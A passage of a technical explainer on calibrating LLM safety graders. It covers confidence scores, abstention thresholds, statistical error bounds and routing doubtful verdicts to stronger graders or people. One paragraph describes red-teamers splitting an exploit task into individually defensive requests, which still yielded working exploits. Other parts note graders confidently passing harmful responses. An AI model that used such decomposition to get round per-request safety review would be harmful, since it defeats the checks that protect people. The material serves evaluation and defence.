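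An option to abstain would be unlikely to catch errors caused by a consistent bias, because the bias itself would not lead the grader to mark those items as doubtful. Four of the five models that graded their own answers rated them more favourably than graders from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. A developer whose grader and tested model come from the same family could have the same problem.

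### Reversing the order of two answers

Much of the work on confidence signals for graders concerns preference comparisons, where the grader picks the better of two answers. Graders often favour an answer because of its position, so a confident verdict can have little to do with quality. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) corrects for this with Bidirectional Preference Entropy, which takes two calls and needs token probabilities.

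The grader first sees answer A followed by answer B, then the same answers in reverse. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities it gives to A being better in the two calls. The method averages them and computes the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50%:

p̄ = (p₁ + p₂)/2

s = −[p̄ log p̄ + (1 − p̄) log(1 − p̄)]

Suppose the grader prefers A with 90% probability when A comes first but only 20% when A comes second. The average is 55%, so the pipeline would probably abstain, whereas a single call with A first would have shown 90% confidence. If the two probabilities were 90% and 88%, the average would be 89% and the pipeline could issue the verdict.

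Badshah and colleagues tested this with four open-weight models on three sets of 2,000 human-labelled comparisons. AUROC improved over token probability in all 12 combinations of model and set. For Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench it rose from 0.704 to 0.777, but for Llama-3.1-70B it never rose by more than 0.01. Reversing the order therefore helps most when position is distorting the scores, and it can't remove a bias that is the same in both orders, such as a preference for longer answers.

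Stated confidence was nearly useless for ranking errors, with an AUROC between 0.450 and 0.502, but it had a lower calibration error than Bidirectional Preference Entropy in seven of the 12 combinations.

### Simulating several annotators

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, start from the way people handle subjective labels, which is to ask several annotators and see whether they agree. Their method, Simulated Annotators, prompts the grader N times. Each prompt contains K examples of one human annotator's past decisions and asks the grader to predict that annotator's verdict on the new item. The confidence score is the highest average probability of any verdict:

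c(x) = max over y of (1/N) Σ P(y | x, examples from annotator j)

where the sum runs over the N annotators. With N and K both set to five, the method takes five calls with longer prompts and 25 example decisions. If the data has only one label per item, each prompt can use a different set of items instead of a different annotator.

The table shows GPT-4-turbo's results in comparing chatbot answers (AlpacaEval) and summaries (TL;DR). The third row is a control in which Jung and colleagues kept the example items but assigned their labels at random.

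| Confidence signal | AlpacaEval ECE | AlpacaEval AUROC | TL;DR ECE | TL;DR AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| Five prompts with random labels | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| Simulated Annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

Random labels produced most of the improvement in calibration on both datasets and more than three-quarters of the improvement in AUROC on AlpacaEval. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from adding examples and averaging over varied prompts, not from imitating particular people. On TL;DR, however, the AUROC gain was smaller, and nearly all of it required real labels.

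Five calls may be more than the developer needs. In a pipeline that passed doubtful comparisons to stronger models, going from one simulated annotator to five raised coverage from 60.9% to 63.2% at the same target for agreement with people, but made the calls more than four times as expensive. Sampling long chains of reasoning was a worse use of money. Jung and colleagues sampled 20 chains per item from Mistral-7B, and the best score based on how much they varied had an AUROC of 0.572 on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.632 for Simulated Annotators with five calls.

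The method seems to detect real disagreement. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels for each of 600 comparisons. On average, 81.5% of annotators chose the majority label on items where the pipeline abstained, compared with 90.2% on the others. The signal is therefore suited to ambiguous items, but it is less likely to help with mistakes the grader makes under every prompt, such as misreading unfamiliar slang.

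Counting votes instead of averaging probabilities can erase the benefit. Badshah and colleagues tested a vote-counting version, and it ranked errors worse than plain token probability in all six comparisons. Five votes between two answers can give a confidence of only 60%, 80% or 100%, so many items tie. Developers who have token probabilities should average them instead.

### Adapting these signals to safe/unsafe grading

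Jung et al. and Badshah et al. tested their methods only on preference comparisons, so their results don't show how well the methods would work for safe/unsafe grading. A safety grader normally sees one response, so there is no order to reverse. The nearest equivalent is to change something else that shouldn't affect the verdict. For example, the developer could ask the grader once whether the response is unsafe and once whether it is safe, convert both answers to a probability of "unsafe", and average them.

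There is some reason to expect that asking a grader two versions of a question will expose errors. In *Safety-Flag*, changing the names of the two labels reversed the direction of some graders' errors. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Jev-as-a-Reward* that graders built to return probabilities can follow an option's name instead of its definition, and can give inconsistent probabilities to logically related questions. They responded by using one fixed question throughout. A developer could instead ask both versions and review items where the answers conflict, after checking on labelled items that conflicts predict errors.

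Simulated Annotators needs less redesign. The developer would give the grader the written policy and examples of requests with human-labelled responses, and the grader would predict whether each annotator would fail the new response. The developer would need separate labelled items to measure the grader. Because unsafe responses are rare, the developer would probably include more of them in the examples than a random sample would contain, which could raise the predicted probabilities of failure and make recalibration necessary.

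Both methods also produce a final score that treats the two verdicts symmetrically, although the developer considers one kind of wrong verdict worse than the other. The developer should keep the averaged probability that the response is unsafe and apply its thresholds of 0.02 and 0.80 to that. It should also measure ranking separately for passes and fails, since overall AUROC could improve only because the signal got better at finding the less serious errors.

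Errors in safety grading may be very one-sided. Lee and colleagues checked a commercial grader called Jev, which returns a probability without any text, against human labels. They treated a verdict as confident above 93%. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses (11.2%) and never confidently failed a harmless one. It made these false passes despite being well calibrated on average, with an expected calibration error of 0.014.

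Raising the threshold to 99% cut the confident false passes to 1.9% of harmful responses, but the share of items sent for a second opinion grew from 19.4% to 63%. If those shares carried over to the developer's 1,000 responses, the stricter threshold would add about 436 reviews at a cost of 872, and prevent four or five false passes that would have cost about 465. The developer would do better to look for a signal that scores those false passes lower than the correct passes around them. Averaging over several prompts might do this if the errors depend on wording, but probably not if the grader fails to recognise the harm.

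### A second model that predicts errors

The developer can also combine signals by collecting several scores from each call and training a second model on human-labelled examples to predict whether the verdict is right. Bachar and colleagues built such an error predictor for content moderation. All its inputs come from the original call, so the main additional requirement is human labels for about 3,500 training items for text and 800 for video.

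Bachar and colleagues prompt the grader to return a single number: 0 for "no", 1 for "yes", 2 for inconclusive evidence or 3 for an inconclusive definition. Code 2 covers problems such as missing context or an ambiguous video frame, and code 3 covers cases that the policy doesn't settle. The researchers propose sending code 2 cases to senior reviewers and using code 3 cases to update the policy. The graders rarely used either code, and the published results don't show whether they chose the right one.

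The predictor combines these codes with two other groups of inputs. One consists of the highest token probability, the gap between the top two probabilities, and the entropy of the distribution, calculated both for the top five tokens and for the four valid codes alone. The other is stated confidence, as a number from 0 to 100 and as one of five bands from "very low" to "very high". Bachar and colleagues also computed scores from written reasoning but left them out because reasoning made the graders more confident without improving calibration.

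The second model is a ridge regression, a linear model that penalises large weights. A calibration step turns its output into a probability that the grader's label is right. The table compares the model's AUROC with that of the best single score computed from token probabilities.

| Grader | Text, best single score | Text, error predictor | Video, best single score | Video, error predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
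| gpt-4o-mini | 0.836 | 0.935 | 0.840 | 0.887 |
| gpt-4o | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.850 | 0.844 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.849 | 0.842 |
| gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.822 | 0.876 | 0.752 | 0.683 |
| gemini-2.0-flash-lite | 0.857 | 0.898 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| gemini-2.0-flash-001 | 0.828 | 0.863 | 0.625 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.743 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-32B | – | – | 0.748 | 0.747 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | – | – | 0.708 | 0.707 |

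On English text, the predictor ranked errors better for all seven graders, with by far the largest gain for gpt-4o-mini and a negligible one for gpt-4o. On short videos in 12 languages, it improved AUROC for only three of nine graders and clearly lowered it for gemini-2.5-flash-lite. The video test set contained only 45 errors per grader, so small differences mean little, and 800 training items may have been too few for material this varied.

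For gpt-4o-mini on text, review was much more efficient with the error predictor than with the best single score. The published scores imply that about 71% of the 148 reviews the predictor triggered found an error, compared with 35% of the 331 triggered by the single score.

### Correcting the published savings

The reported fall in cost for gpt-4o-mini on text, from $132 to $38, rests on the formula that counts each caught error twice. With M as the cost of a missed error and R as the cost of a review, Bachar and colleagues calculate the total as

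M × (missed errors) + (R − M) × (caught errors) + R × (unnecessary reviews)

The −M in the second term is the double count, and it changes which labels seem worth reviewing. Under Chow's rule, a label that has probability e of being wrong needs review when e is above R/M, which is 0.64 with their costs. In the published formula, reviewing the label has an expected cost of only R − eM, compared with eM for trusting it, so review looks worthwhile when

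R − eM < eM, or e > R/(2M)

That puts the break-even point at 0.32, half of what it should be. Bachar and colleagues chose their cut-off by minimising this formula, and it fell near a 50% chance of the label being right. At their own costs, a label with a 45% chance isn't worth reviewing, but their pipeline would typically send it to a person.

The corrected saving over no review was only about 7%. Bachar and colleagues also tested other cost ratios, but those results are hard to interpret. At a fixed cut-off, the formula's total must rise as reviews become more expensive. For gpt-4o-mini, however, the published totals are 78, 38 and 178 when a review costs 0.4, 0.64 and 0.9 times as much as an error. All seven text graders show the same dip at 0.64. The middle figures match the dollar costs in the main results, so the table may mix two units.

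The same caution applies to the tests of which inputs matter, because their percentages also depend on the faulty formula. When Bachar and colleagues removed one group of inputs at a time, dropping the token-probability scores raised the cost most for most graders, and dropping stated confidence raised it by about 5% to 15%. Dropping the two inconclusive codes had a visible effect for the two flash-lite models. Still, the results suggest that a rarely used "cannot judge" label can be more useful as one input among several than as the only trigger for abstention.

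### Finding enough errors to learn from

An error predictor needs many examples of errors, and a good grader makes few. The developer's grader makes 40 errors per 1,000 responses, so collecting 150 errors would take about 3,750 labelled responses. Only ten of the 40 are false passes, so a predictor trained on that set would mostly learn to recognise false failures, which are a tenth as serious. Collecting 150 false passes from a random sample would take about 15,000 labelled responses.

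The developer can label fewer items by deliberately collecting difficult ones, such as responses to attacks that have fooled the grader before. It then has to correct the predicted probabilities, because errors will be more common in the training set than in the evaluation. Bachar and colleagues created a similar imbalance by removing many correct labels from their data. About one in six of their text test items was an error, compared with one in 25 for the developer. The developer needs to retest the predictor, and remeasure the grader's error rates, whenever the model, prompt or policy changes.

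Access to the grader's internal activations may reduce the number of labels needed. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) trains a small model on these activations with 256 human labels, and finds that its confidence is a better guide to abstention than the margin of the grader's own verdict. The method works only if the developer can inspect the grader's activations, and its tests again used preference comparisons. The gains were smaller on benchmarks where answer length was a weaker clue to the preferred answer, which suggests that the small model partly relied on length. Refusals are often short and harmful answers long, so before relying on such a signal, a safety developer should check that it still assigns lower confidence to wrong verdicts when responses are of similar length.

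## Setting the thresholds on labelled data

Even recalibrated probabilities are only roughly accurate, so the developer has to test its thresholds against human labels. It can, for example, set an error limit for the grader's verdicts and look for the loosest threshold that meets it.

Suppose the limit is 2%. The developer randomly samples 1,000 responses of the kind the grader will judge, and people label them. The developer then runs the grader on them with the same prompt, policy and confidence score that it will use later. If the developer needs to fit a temperature or train an error predictor, it uses other items, because a score fitted to the labelled set would look better there than on new responses. The developer then tests thresholds from the strictest to the loosest, stops at the first that fails, and checks the last one that passed on fresh items.

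Labelling 1,000 responses takes as much work as reading every response in the developer's evaluation, so it is worthwhile only if the developer will reuse the grader, for example on each new version of its model.

### Thresholds that only just meet the limit

One shortcut is to try every threshold and keep the loosest one whose observed error rate is within the limit. Suppose the limit is 2% and the labelled set has 1,000 verdicts. If 19 of the 950 most confident verdicts are wrong, their error rate is exactly 2%, so the developer would accept those 950 and have the grader abstain on the other 50.

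But the true error rate at that threshold could easily be 1.5% or 2.5%. An observed rate is about as likely to be too low as too high, so if a threshold only just meets the limit on one sample, its error rate on new items will exceed the limit about half the time. The search makes this worse because, among many thresholds near the limit, it favours those where the labelled items happened to be easy.

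Jung and colleagues measured how often the shortcut fails on TL;DR, where the grader picks the better of two summaries. They set a target of 90% agreement with people, chose thresholds on 500 labelled comparisons, and repeated the test over 1,000 random splits of the data. With GPT-4-turbo as the grader, the shortcut met the target in only 47.5% of runs. Their own method, which uses fixed sequence testing, met it in 90.8%. Its coverage was only slightly lower, at 55.7% compared with 57.7% for the shortcut. The comparison is imperfect because their method used a chain of three models, and GPT-4-turbo gave only 43.5% of the verdicts.

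Results on two sets of chatbot answers were similar. The shortcut with GPT-4-turbo succeeded in 54.4% and 56.5% of runs, while fixed sequence testing succeeded in 91.0% and 90.2%. Trusting the model's confidence without any labels did much worse. On one of these sets, accepting every verdict with at least 85% confidence achieved 85% agreement in only 1 of 1,000 runs.

### An upper bound on the error rate

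Fixed sequence testing replaces the observed error rate with an upper bound on the true one. Suppose a threshold accepts n verdicts in the labelled set and k of them are wrong. If the true error rate is R, the number of wrong verdicts follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The probability of seeing k or fewer is

P(k or fewer) = Σ C(n, i) · R^i · (1 − R)^(n − i), summed over i from 0 to k

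where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. This probability shrinks as R grows. The upper bound is the value of R at which it falls to δ, the risk of a wrong conclusion that the developer is willing to take. With δ at 10%, any error rate above the bound would produce a result this good less than a tenth of the time, and the developer has 90% assurance that the true rate is no higher.

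If none of the accepted verdicts is wrong, only the first term remains, and the bound solves (1 − R)^n = δ. To show that the error rate is at most α, the developer therefore needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For a 5% limit this gives 44.9, or 45 items. For a 1% limit it gives 229.1, or 230 items. Each wrong verdict raises the requirement:

| Wrong verdicts among those accepted | Items needed for a 10% limit | Items needed for a 5% limit | Items needed for a 1% limit |
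|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 45 | 230 |
| 1 | 38 | 77 | 388 |
| 2 | 52 | 105 | 531 |

A developer should plan for more items than the first row suggests, because even a good grader makes some mistakes. At 90% coverage, the developer's grader has a selective risk of 1.3%. For a 2% limit, 114 accepted items are enough if every verdict is right, but this grader would get all 114 right only about 22% of the time.

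### Testing from strictest to loosest

The developer lists its thresholds before it looks at the labels, then tests them in order. Each row of the table is one threshold. The labelled set has the same pattern of errors as the developer's 1,000 responses.

| Verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 0.8% | Continue |
| 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 1.1% | Continue |
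| 800 | 7 | 0.9% | 1.5% | Continue |
| 900 | 12 | 1.3% | 1.97% | Continue |
| 940 | 17 | 1.8% | 2.5% | Stop |
| 950 | 19 | 2.0% | Not tested | – |

The developer uses the threshold that accepted 900 verdicts. With the shortcut, the developer would have chosen the threshold in the last row, where the true error rate could be as high as 2.7%.

The fixed order matters because each test has up to a 10% chance of approving a threshold that breaks the limit. If the developer ran 20 tests and kept the loosest threshold that succeeded, those chances would add up. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each would have a δ of 0.5%, and a 5% limit would need 104 accepted items without an error instead of 45.

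Fixed sequence testing needs no such correction. The developer can end up with a threshold whose true error rate is above the limit only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test by luck, which happens at most 10% of the time. This bound holds however many thresholds are on the list, but not if the developer continues past a failure because the next threshold looks better.

The strictest threshold, which is tested first, must also accept enough verdicts for the test to be able to pass. If the error limit is 5% and this threshold accepts only 30 verdicts, the test fails even when all 30 are right, and the developer has to abstain on everything. The developer can avoid this by choosing the first threshold from the scores of earlier, unlabelled responses, since those scores don't show whether a verdict is wrong.

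Luck also affects coverage. With 13 wrong verdicts among the 900 instead of 12, the upper bound would have been 2.1% and the developer would have had to use the threshold that accepted only 800. A grader with a true error rate of 1.3% makes 12 or fewer mistakes in 900 verdicts only about 58% of the time. A larger labelled set would make a good threshold less likely to fail.

If the developer plans to pass abstained items to other graders, each grader needs its own threshold. Jung and colleagues divide δ equally among the graders and test each one on the labelled items that the previous graders left undecided. With three graders and a δ of 10%, each grader must judge 67 items without an error to meet a 5% limit on its error rate.

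The last step is to label fresh items and use them to recalculate the upper bound for the chosen threshold only. The theory doesn't require this if the developer followed the procedure exactly, but developers often try several prompts or confidence scores on the same labelled set, which makes a bad threshold more likely to pass by chance. The fresh set should be large for the same reason the labelled set should be. The developer also shouldn't keep drawing new sets until the threshold passes, because a threshold that breaks the limit has up to a 27% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

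### Guarantees that hold on average

The binomial bound can reject thresholds that are good enough. *LEC* (2025) argues that such bounds are often too conservative and proposes a less demanding rule. Badshah and colleagues adopted that rule in SCOPE, their method for choosing the better of two answers. Like other conformal methods, SCOPE uses labelled items to set limits on errors without assuming that the model's probabilities are accurate.

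With an error limit of α, SCOPE adds 1 − α to a running total for each wrong verdict it accepts and subtracts α for each right one. It chooses the loosest threshold at which the total is −1 or lower. If a threshold accepts n verdicts and k are wrong, this condition becomes

k ≤ αn − 1

The 1 is a reserve for the next, unseen item, which could add almost that much to the total.

Suppose the limit is 10% and a threshold accepts 60 verdicts, five of them wrong. SCOPE adds 0.9 for each wrong verdict and subtracts 0.1 for each correct one, which gives 5 × 0.9 − 55 × 0.1 = −1, so it allows the threshold. The binomial upper bound on the error rate is about 15%, which is above the limit. Fixed sequence testing would allow at most two errors in 60 accepted verdicts, and would need 91 accepted verdicts to allow five.

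The two methods offer different guarantees. If many developers each drew their own labelled set, fixed sequence testing should give at least 90% of them a threshold that meets the limit. SCOPE's guarantee covers only the average over all the labelled sets. If half the developers had an error rate of 5% and half had 15%, and all accepted equally many verdicts, the average would be 10% even though half were over the limit. A developer with one labelled set and one release decision needs the kind of guarantee that fixed sequence testing offers. An average may be enough for a company that sets new thresholds every week and cares about its total number of errors.

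Badshah and colleagues tested SCOPE over 1,000 random splits of each dataset. With a limit of 10%, average error rates were between 9.7% and 9.9%. Coverage varied much more:

| Grader | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

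Tightening the limit to 5% cut coverage on MT-Bench to 1.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.2% for Llama-3.1-70B. Averages so close to the limit suggest that many individual splits exceeded it.

Badshah and colleagues report that SCOPE accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as a baseline that used the observed error rate. The gain must come from SCOPE's better confidence score, not its threshold rule. SCOPE averaged the probabilities from both orders of the two answers, while the baseline used token probability. With the same scores, the baseline would accept at least as many verdicts as SCOPE, because its threshold leaves no safety margin.

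SCOPE's guarantee also has a flaw. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed a case in which the rule exceeds its error limit even on average. Verdicts are right for the most confident 10% of items, wrong for the next 10%, right for the next 40% and wrong for the rest. With 25 labelled items and a limit of 20%, the exact error rate among accepted verdicts is 20.8%. Wang is also the lead author of *LEC*, where the rule originated.

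The published proof treats the new item as interchangeable with the labelled ones, but the rule fits the threshold to the labelled items alone. This is harmless when loosening the threshold can only increase the quantity that the developer wants to limit. SCOPE's running total can go up or down as the threshold loosens, and Angelopoulos (2026) warns in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* that standard conformal risk control can then fail arbitrarily badly. The size of the problem depends on how much adding or removing one labelled item changes the result.

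An excess of 0.8 percentage points is small, and the excess may be smaller on real data than in the constructed example. When Wang and colleagues ran the rule on three question-answering datasets, the observed error rate exceeded the limit in 21 of 60 settings, but the excess was clearly larger than the variation between splits in only four. Their repaired rule starts from a threshold tested on separate data and loosens it by a limited number of items. It can be very cautious. With Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions and a limit of 20%, it accepted 0.4% of answers, while the original rule accepted 34.7%. Learn-then-Test, the general approach behind fixed sequence testing, accepted more answers than the repaired rule in 51 of the 60 settings, so the developer currently has little reason to give up the stronger guarantee.

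Another option is to limit wrong accepted verdicts as a share of all items, including abstentions. That share never falls as the threshold loosens, so the simpler conformal argument works. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives an example with 300 labelled items and a limit of 6.5%. The rule lets through at most 18 wrong answers, which keeps the expected error rate at or below 19/301, or 6.3%. But heavy abstention makes this target easier to meet. A pipeline that accepts only 100 of 1,000 verdicts and gets 60 of those wrong has a share of 6%, which is within the limit.

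A related mistake is to assume that a grader's verdicts have the same error rate as the conformal prediction sets they come from. For each item, conformal prediction returns the set of labels it can't rule out. A pipeline can issue a verdict when the set contains one label and abstain when it contains both or neither. Suppose the sets leave out the true label 5% of the time, and half contain one label and half contain both. A set with both labels always includes the true one, so all the errors are in the single-label sets, and 10% of the issued verdicts are wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had used incorrect formulas for this error rate. They also show that when a developer sets the threshold once on a fixed labelled set, a sound guarantee must state both a limit on the error rate and the probability of meeting it.

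### A limit on missed harm

When harm is rare, even a perfectly reliable limit on the error rate can be the wrong target. If the pipeline passes 1,000 responses and 30 are unsafe, the error rate is only 3%, even though the grader has missed every unsafe response.

The developer should instead limit the miss rate, the share of all unsafe responses that the pipeline passes. Unsafe responses that it fails or sends to review don't count as missed. When the developer's pipeline abstains on 100 items, it passes four of the 50 unsafe responses, a miss rate of 8%. Applying the same binomial bound to the unsafe responses gives an upper bound of about 15%. The developer's 1,000 responses contain too few unsafe ones to establish a much lower bound.

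To show that the miss rate is at most 1%, the developer needs 230 unsafe responses with no misses. To find that many, it would have to label about 11,500 random responses if 2% of responses are unsafe, or about 4,600 at its own base rate of 5%. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1% only on average would require just 99 unsafe responses with no misses, because the miss rate can only rise as the pass threshold loosens. Finding those 99 would still mean labelling about 4,950 random responses at a base rate of 2%.

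Enriched sampling reduces the work by labelling a larger share of the responses likely to be unsafe. Suppose the developer has 10,000 unlabelled responses, of which the grader would pass 9,000 and fail or abstain on the other 1,000. The developer labels all 1,000 and finds 160 unsafe responses. It also labels a random 900 of the 9,000 passes and finds four unsafe ones.

Counting these labels directly gives four misses among 164 unsafe responses, or 2.4%. But the developer labelled only a tenth of the passes, so each miss stands for ten. The corrected estimate is 40 misses among 200 unsafe responses, or 20%. Without the correction, the developer would have underestimated the miss rate by a factor of about eight, because it had labelled a larger share of the responses that the grader did not pass.

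The estimate of missed harm is still uncertain after the correction because it rests on four responses. The binomial upper bound for four in 900 is about 0.9%, or 80 of the 9,000 passes, which would put the miss rate at 33%. To narrow this range, the developer has to label more of the passes. It could start with those that a different grader would fail, as long as it records how likely each response was to be chosen and weights the results accordingly.

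The developer could also collect 230 unsafe responses from elsewhere, such as earlier attacks on its models. If the grader missed none, the 1% limit would hold for responses like those. It might not hold for the new evaluation, where attackers may use other methods or the harm may be harder to recognise.

### Separate limits for passes and fails

A pipeline with two thresholds can have a separate accuracy requirement for each kind of verdict. *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, an example from the open-source Python library MAPIE, does this for a grader that detects made-up answers. It requires that at least 85% of "not hallucinated" verdicts and at least 80% of "hallucinated" verdicts be correct, and that the grader abstain no more than 20% of the time, all with 90% confidence.

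Three pairs of thresholds on a small grid met these conditions. The pair with the fewest abstentions was 0.40 and 0.50, which abstained on 8% of new items. Of the "hallucinated" verdicts, 87.3% were right. MAPIE would have set both thresholds at 0.40 and never abstained if it had used only the observed rates. Its "hallucinated" verdicts would then have been right 82.8% of the time on the labelled items but 80.6% of the time on new items, barely above the target. The example uses simulated scores, so it demonstrates the method but doesn't show how well a real grader would do.

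For passes, the developer should limit the miss rate rather than copy the example's limit on "not hallucinated" verdicts. Half of the example's answers are hallucinated, but only 5% of the developer's responses are unsafe, so a program that passed everything would be right 95% of the time and meet an 85% target. For fails, the developer can limit the share that are wrong, since that determines how much of the engineers' time goes on safe responses. In the developer's own evaluation, eight of the 39 remaining fails were wrong, or 21%, and the upper bound on that share is about 31%.

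If the developer searches for the two thresholds separately, either search could yield a bad one. To have 90% confidence that both limits hold, the developer can allow each search a 5% risk of doing so. Showing that the miss rate is at most 1% then requires 299 unsafe responses with no misses, instead of 230.

### Thresholds for each slice

A limit on the error rate can hold overall and still be far exceeded on one slice of the data, such as a type of harm or a language. Suppose the labelled set has 900 accepted verdicts, 800 on fraud and 100 on self-harm. If four of the fraud verdicts and eight of the self-harm verdicts are wrong, the error rate is 1.3% overall, 0.5% for fraud and 8% for self-harm, with an upper bound of about 13% for self-harm.

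Raising the common threshold may not solve this. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on five datasets of text and images in which some feature was a misleading clue to the answer. Abstaining on the least confident predictions improved average accuracy on all five. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, abstaining on half of the items raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

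On CelebA, the classifier had to identify hair colour, and the misleading clue was gender. Abstention lowered accuracy on the worst group because the classifier was more often wrong about that group when it was more confident. The worst groups in all five datasets had unusually many confident errors, which a confidence threshold removes last. Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that made the same number of right and wrong predictions but spread them across groups at random. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group. A safety grader that reacts to alarming words could have a similar problem.

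The developer can test each important slice separately and give it its own threshold. Random sampling would leave rare slices with very few labels, so the developer should draw a fixed number of items from each slice. If the limit on the error rate is 5%, 45 accepted verdicts without an error give 90% assurance that one slice meets it. For 90% assurance that ten slices all meet it, the developer can allow each slice a 1% risk of wrongly passing, which takes 90 error-free accepted verdicts per slice and 900 in total.

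A simpler policy is to keep one threshold but require it to meet the limit in every slice. *Learning What to Skip* (2026) uses a similar rule to choose which steps a group of AI agents can leave out. A threshold has to succeed on every source of test data, because pooling the sources could hide losses in one of them. If no threshold qualifies, the agents never skip that step. With a single threshold for a grader, one difficult slice could force extra abstentions in every slice, so separate thresholds are better where the developer has enough labels.

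Jones and colleagues found that abstention improved accuracy for every group when they had first trained the classifier to be about equally accurate across groups. But a developer that buys its grader usually can't retrain it. If the grader's most confident verdicts on self-harm are wrong too often, no confidence threshold will make those verdicts safe to automate, and the pipeline should abstain on all self-harm cases until the developer has a better grader.

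## Sending abstained cases to stronger graders or people

The developer still needs verdicts on its 100 abstained items. For each one, it can run a stronger grader, fetch more evidence, ask a human reviewer or change the policy. The right choice depends on why the original grader abstained.

Changing the policy is usually slow, but one decision can settle a group of items. Suppose 12 of the 100 are crime stories and no rule covers fiction. Reviewing them one by one would cost only 24, but two reviewers could reach opposite verdicts on similar stories, and more of them would appear in the next evaluation.

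Anthropic faced a harder policy question when it tested Claude Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to make the model reproduce exploits (working attacks on known software flaws) and reported 11 possible failures. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that its policy allowed the model's behavior in all 11. In ten of them, the testers had split the task into requests that were each defensive or educational. Four of those ten sessions still ended in a working exploit, with help from a weaker model. A more careful reader who applied the policy to one request at a time would reach the same verdicts as Anthropic, so whoever owns the policy should decide whether a series of permitted answers counts as a failure.

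### A chain of graders

Sending abstained cases to another model is often the cheapest way to shorten the review queue. Jung and colleagues arrange three graders in a cascade, from cheapest to most expensive: Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. Mistral-7B judges every item, and the pipeline accepts its verdict if its confidence reaches a threshold. Otherwise, the item goes to GPT-3.5-turbo and then, if necessary, to GPT-4-turbo. The pipeline abstains only if all three fall short of their thresholds.

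Jung and colleagues tested the cascade on pairs of chatbot answers, with a target of 80% agreement with people. It met the target while giving verdicts on 79.1% of the pairs and abstaining on the rest. The two cheaper models gave 88.1% of those verdicts, and GPT-4-turbo gave the others. When GPT-4-turbo judged every pair by itself, it agreed with people only 77.8% of the time.

A version that called each model once covered 77.6% of the pairs for 21.5% of the cost of running GPT-4-turbo on all of them. With Mixtral-8x7B in place of GPT-4-turbo, coverage fell to 68.3% and the cost to 12.6%. These costs include only payments to OpenAI, not the computing cost of the open-weight models or any human work on the remaining pairs. The more elaborate confidence score, which simulates five annotators, can cancel the saving. With a target of 85%, a cascade using it cost 2.8 times as much as one GPT-4-turbo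 call per pair.

The cascade also depends on thresholds tested against human labels. Replacing them with a fixed cut-off of 85% confidence raised the share of verdicts given by Mistral-7B, which was badly overconfident, from 23.7% to 57.1%.

For the developer, running a stronger grader on the 100 abstained items might cost 10 in total. If it settles 60 of them, it avoids 60 reviews that would have cost 120. One extra false pass would cost 100 and use up nearly all of that saving. The stronger grader therefore has to be very accurate on the items it settles, and its accuracy on all 1,000 responses doesn't show whether it is.

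Model graders also share some weaknesses. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* finds that graders are better at identifying explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. It also finds that different graders often disagree about the same input. If two graders disagree about investment advice, the developer knows that the item is hard but not which verdict is right.

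### Disagreement as a reason for review

*Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that a person should review a critical judgement when agreement between evaluators is low. In its example, a group of models assesses a patient's risks before an operation. One model acts as the anaesthetist and others act as specialists. Each writes a summary of the risks, and an adjudicator model scores how well the summaries agree.

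The score is a weighted average out of 100, so a summary can score well despite a dangerous omission. Critical items carry 30% of the weight, and missing one limits that part of the score to 0.4. An otherwise perfect summary could therefore still get 82. Clegg and colleagues add a rule that any major omission caps the total at 69 and sends the case to a person. The developer could adopt a similar rule for severe harms, so that one grader's warning about biological weapons triggers a review even if every other grader passes the response.

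Wan and colleagues' comparison of eight graders gives some support for using disagreement between graders to choose which responses to review in safety evaluations. A developer who reviewed only the responses on which those graders disagreed, about a tenth of the total, would have seen four-fifths of the successful attacks.

Agreement is much weaker evidence that a verdict is right. Clegg and colleagues give the example of bleomycin, a cancer drug that can leave a patient's lungs sensitive to high oxygen levels for life. Anaesthetists routinely give extra oxygen, which can cause fatal lung damage in these patients. If the anaesthetist model and the specialist models all fail to flag the drug in the patient's record, their summaries agree and nobody gets a warning.

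The score can also trigger unnecessary reviews. It penalises a summary that has "low oxygen" where the record has an exact figure, even though an anaesthetist would know what to do either way. Clegg and colleagues also point out that a model may not calculate a score in the way it describes, so the developer should use ordinary code to count disagreements. Their case study illustrates the argument but doesn't measure how many errors such a system would catch.

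### Searching for evidence before abstaining

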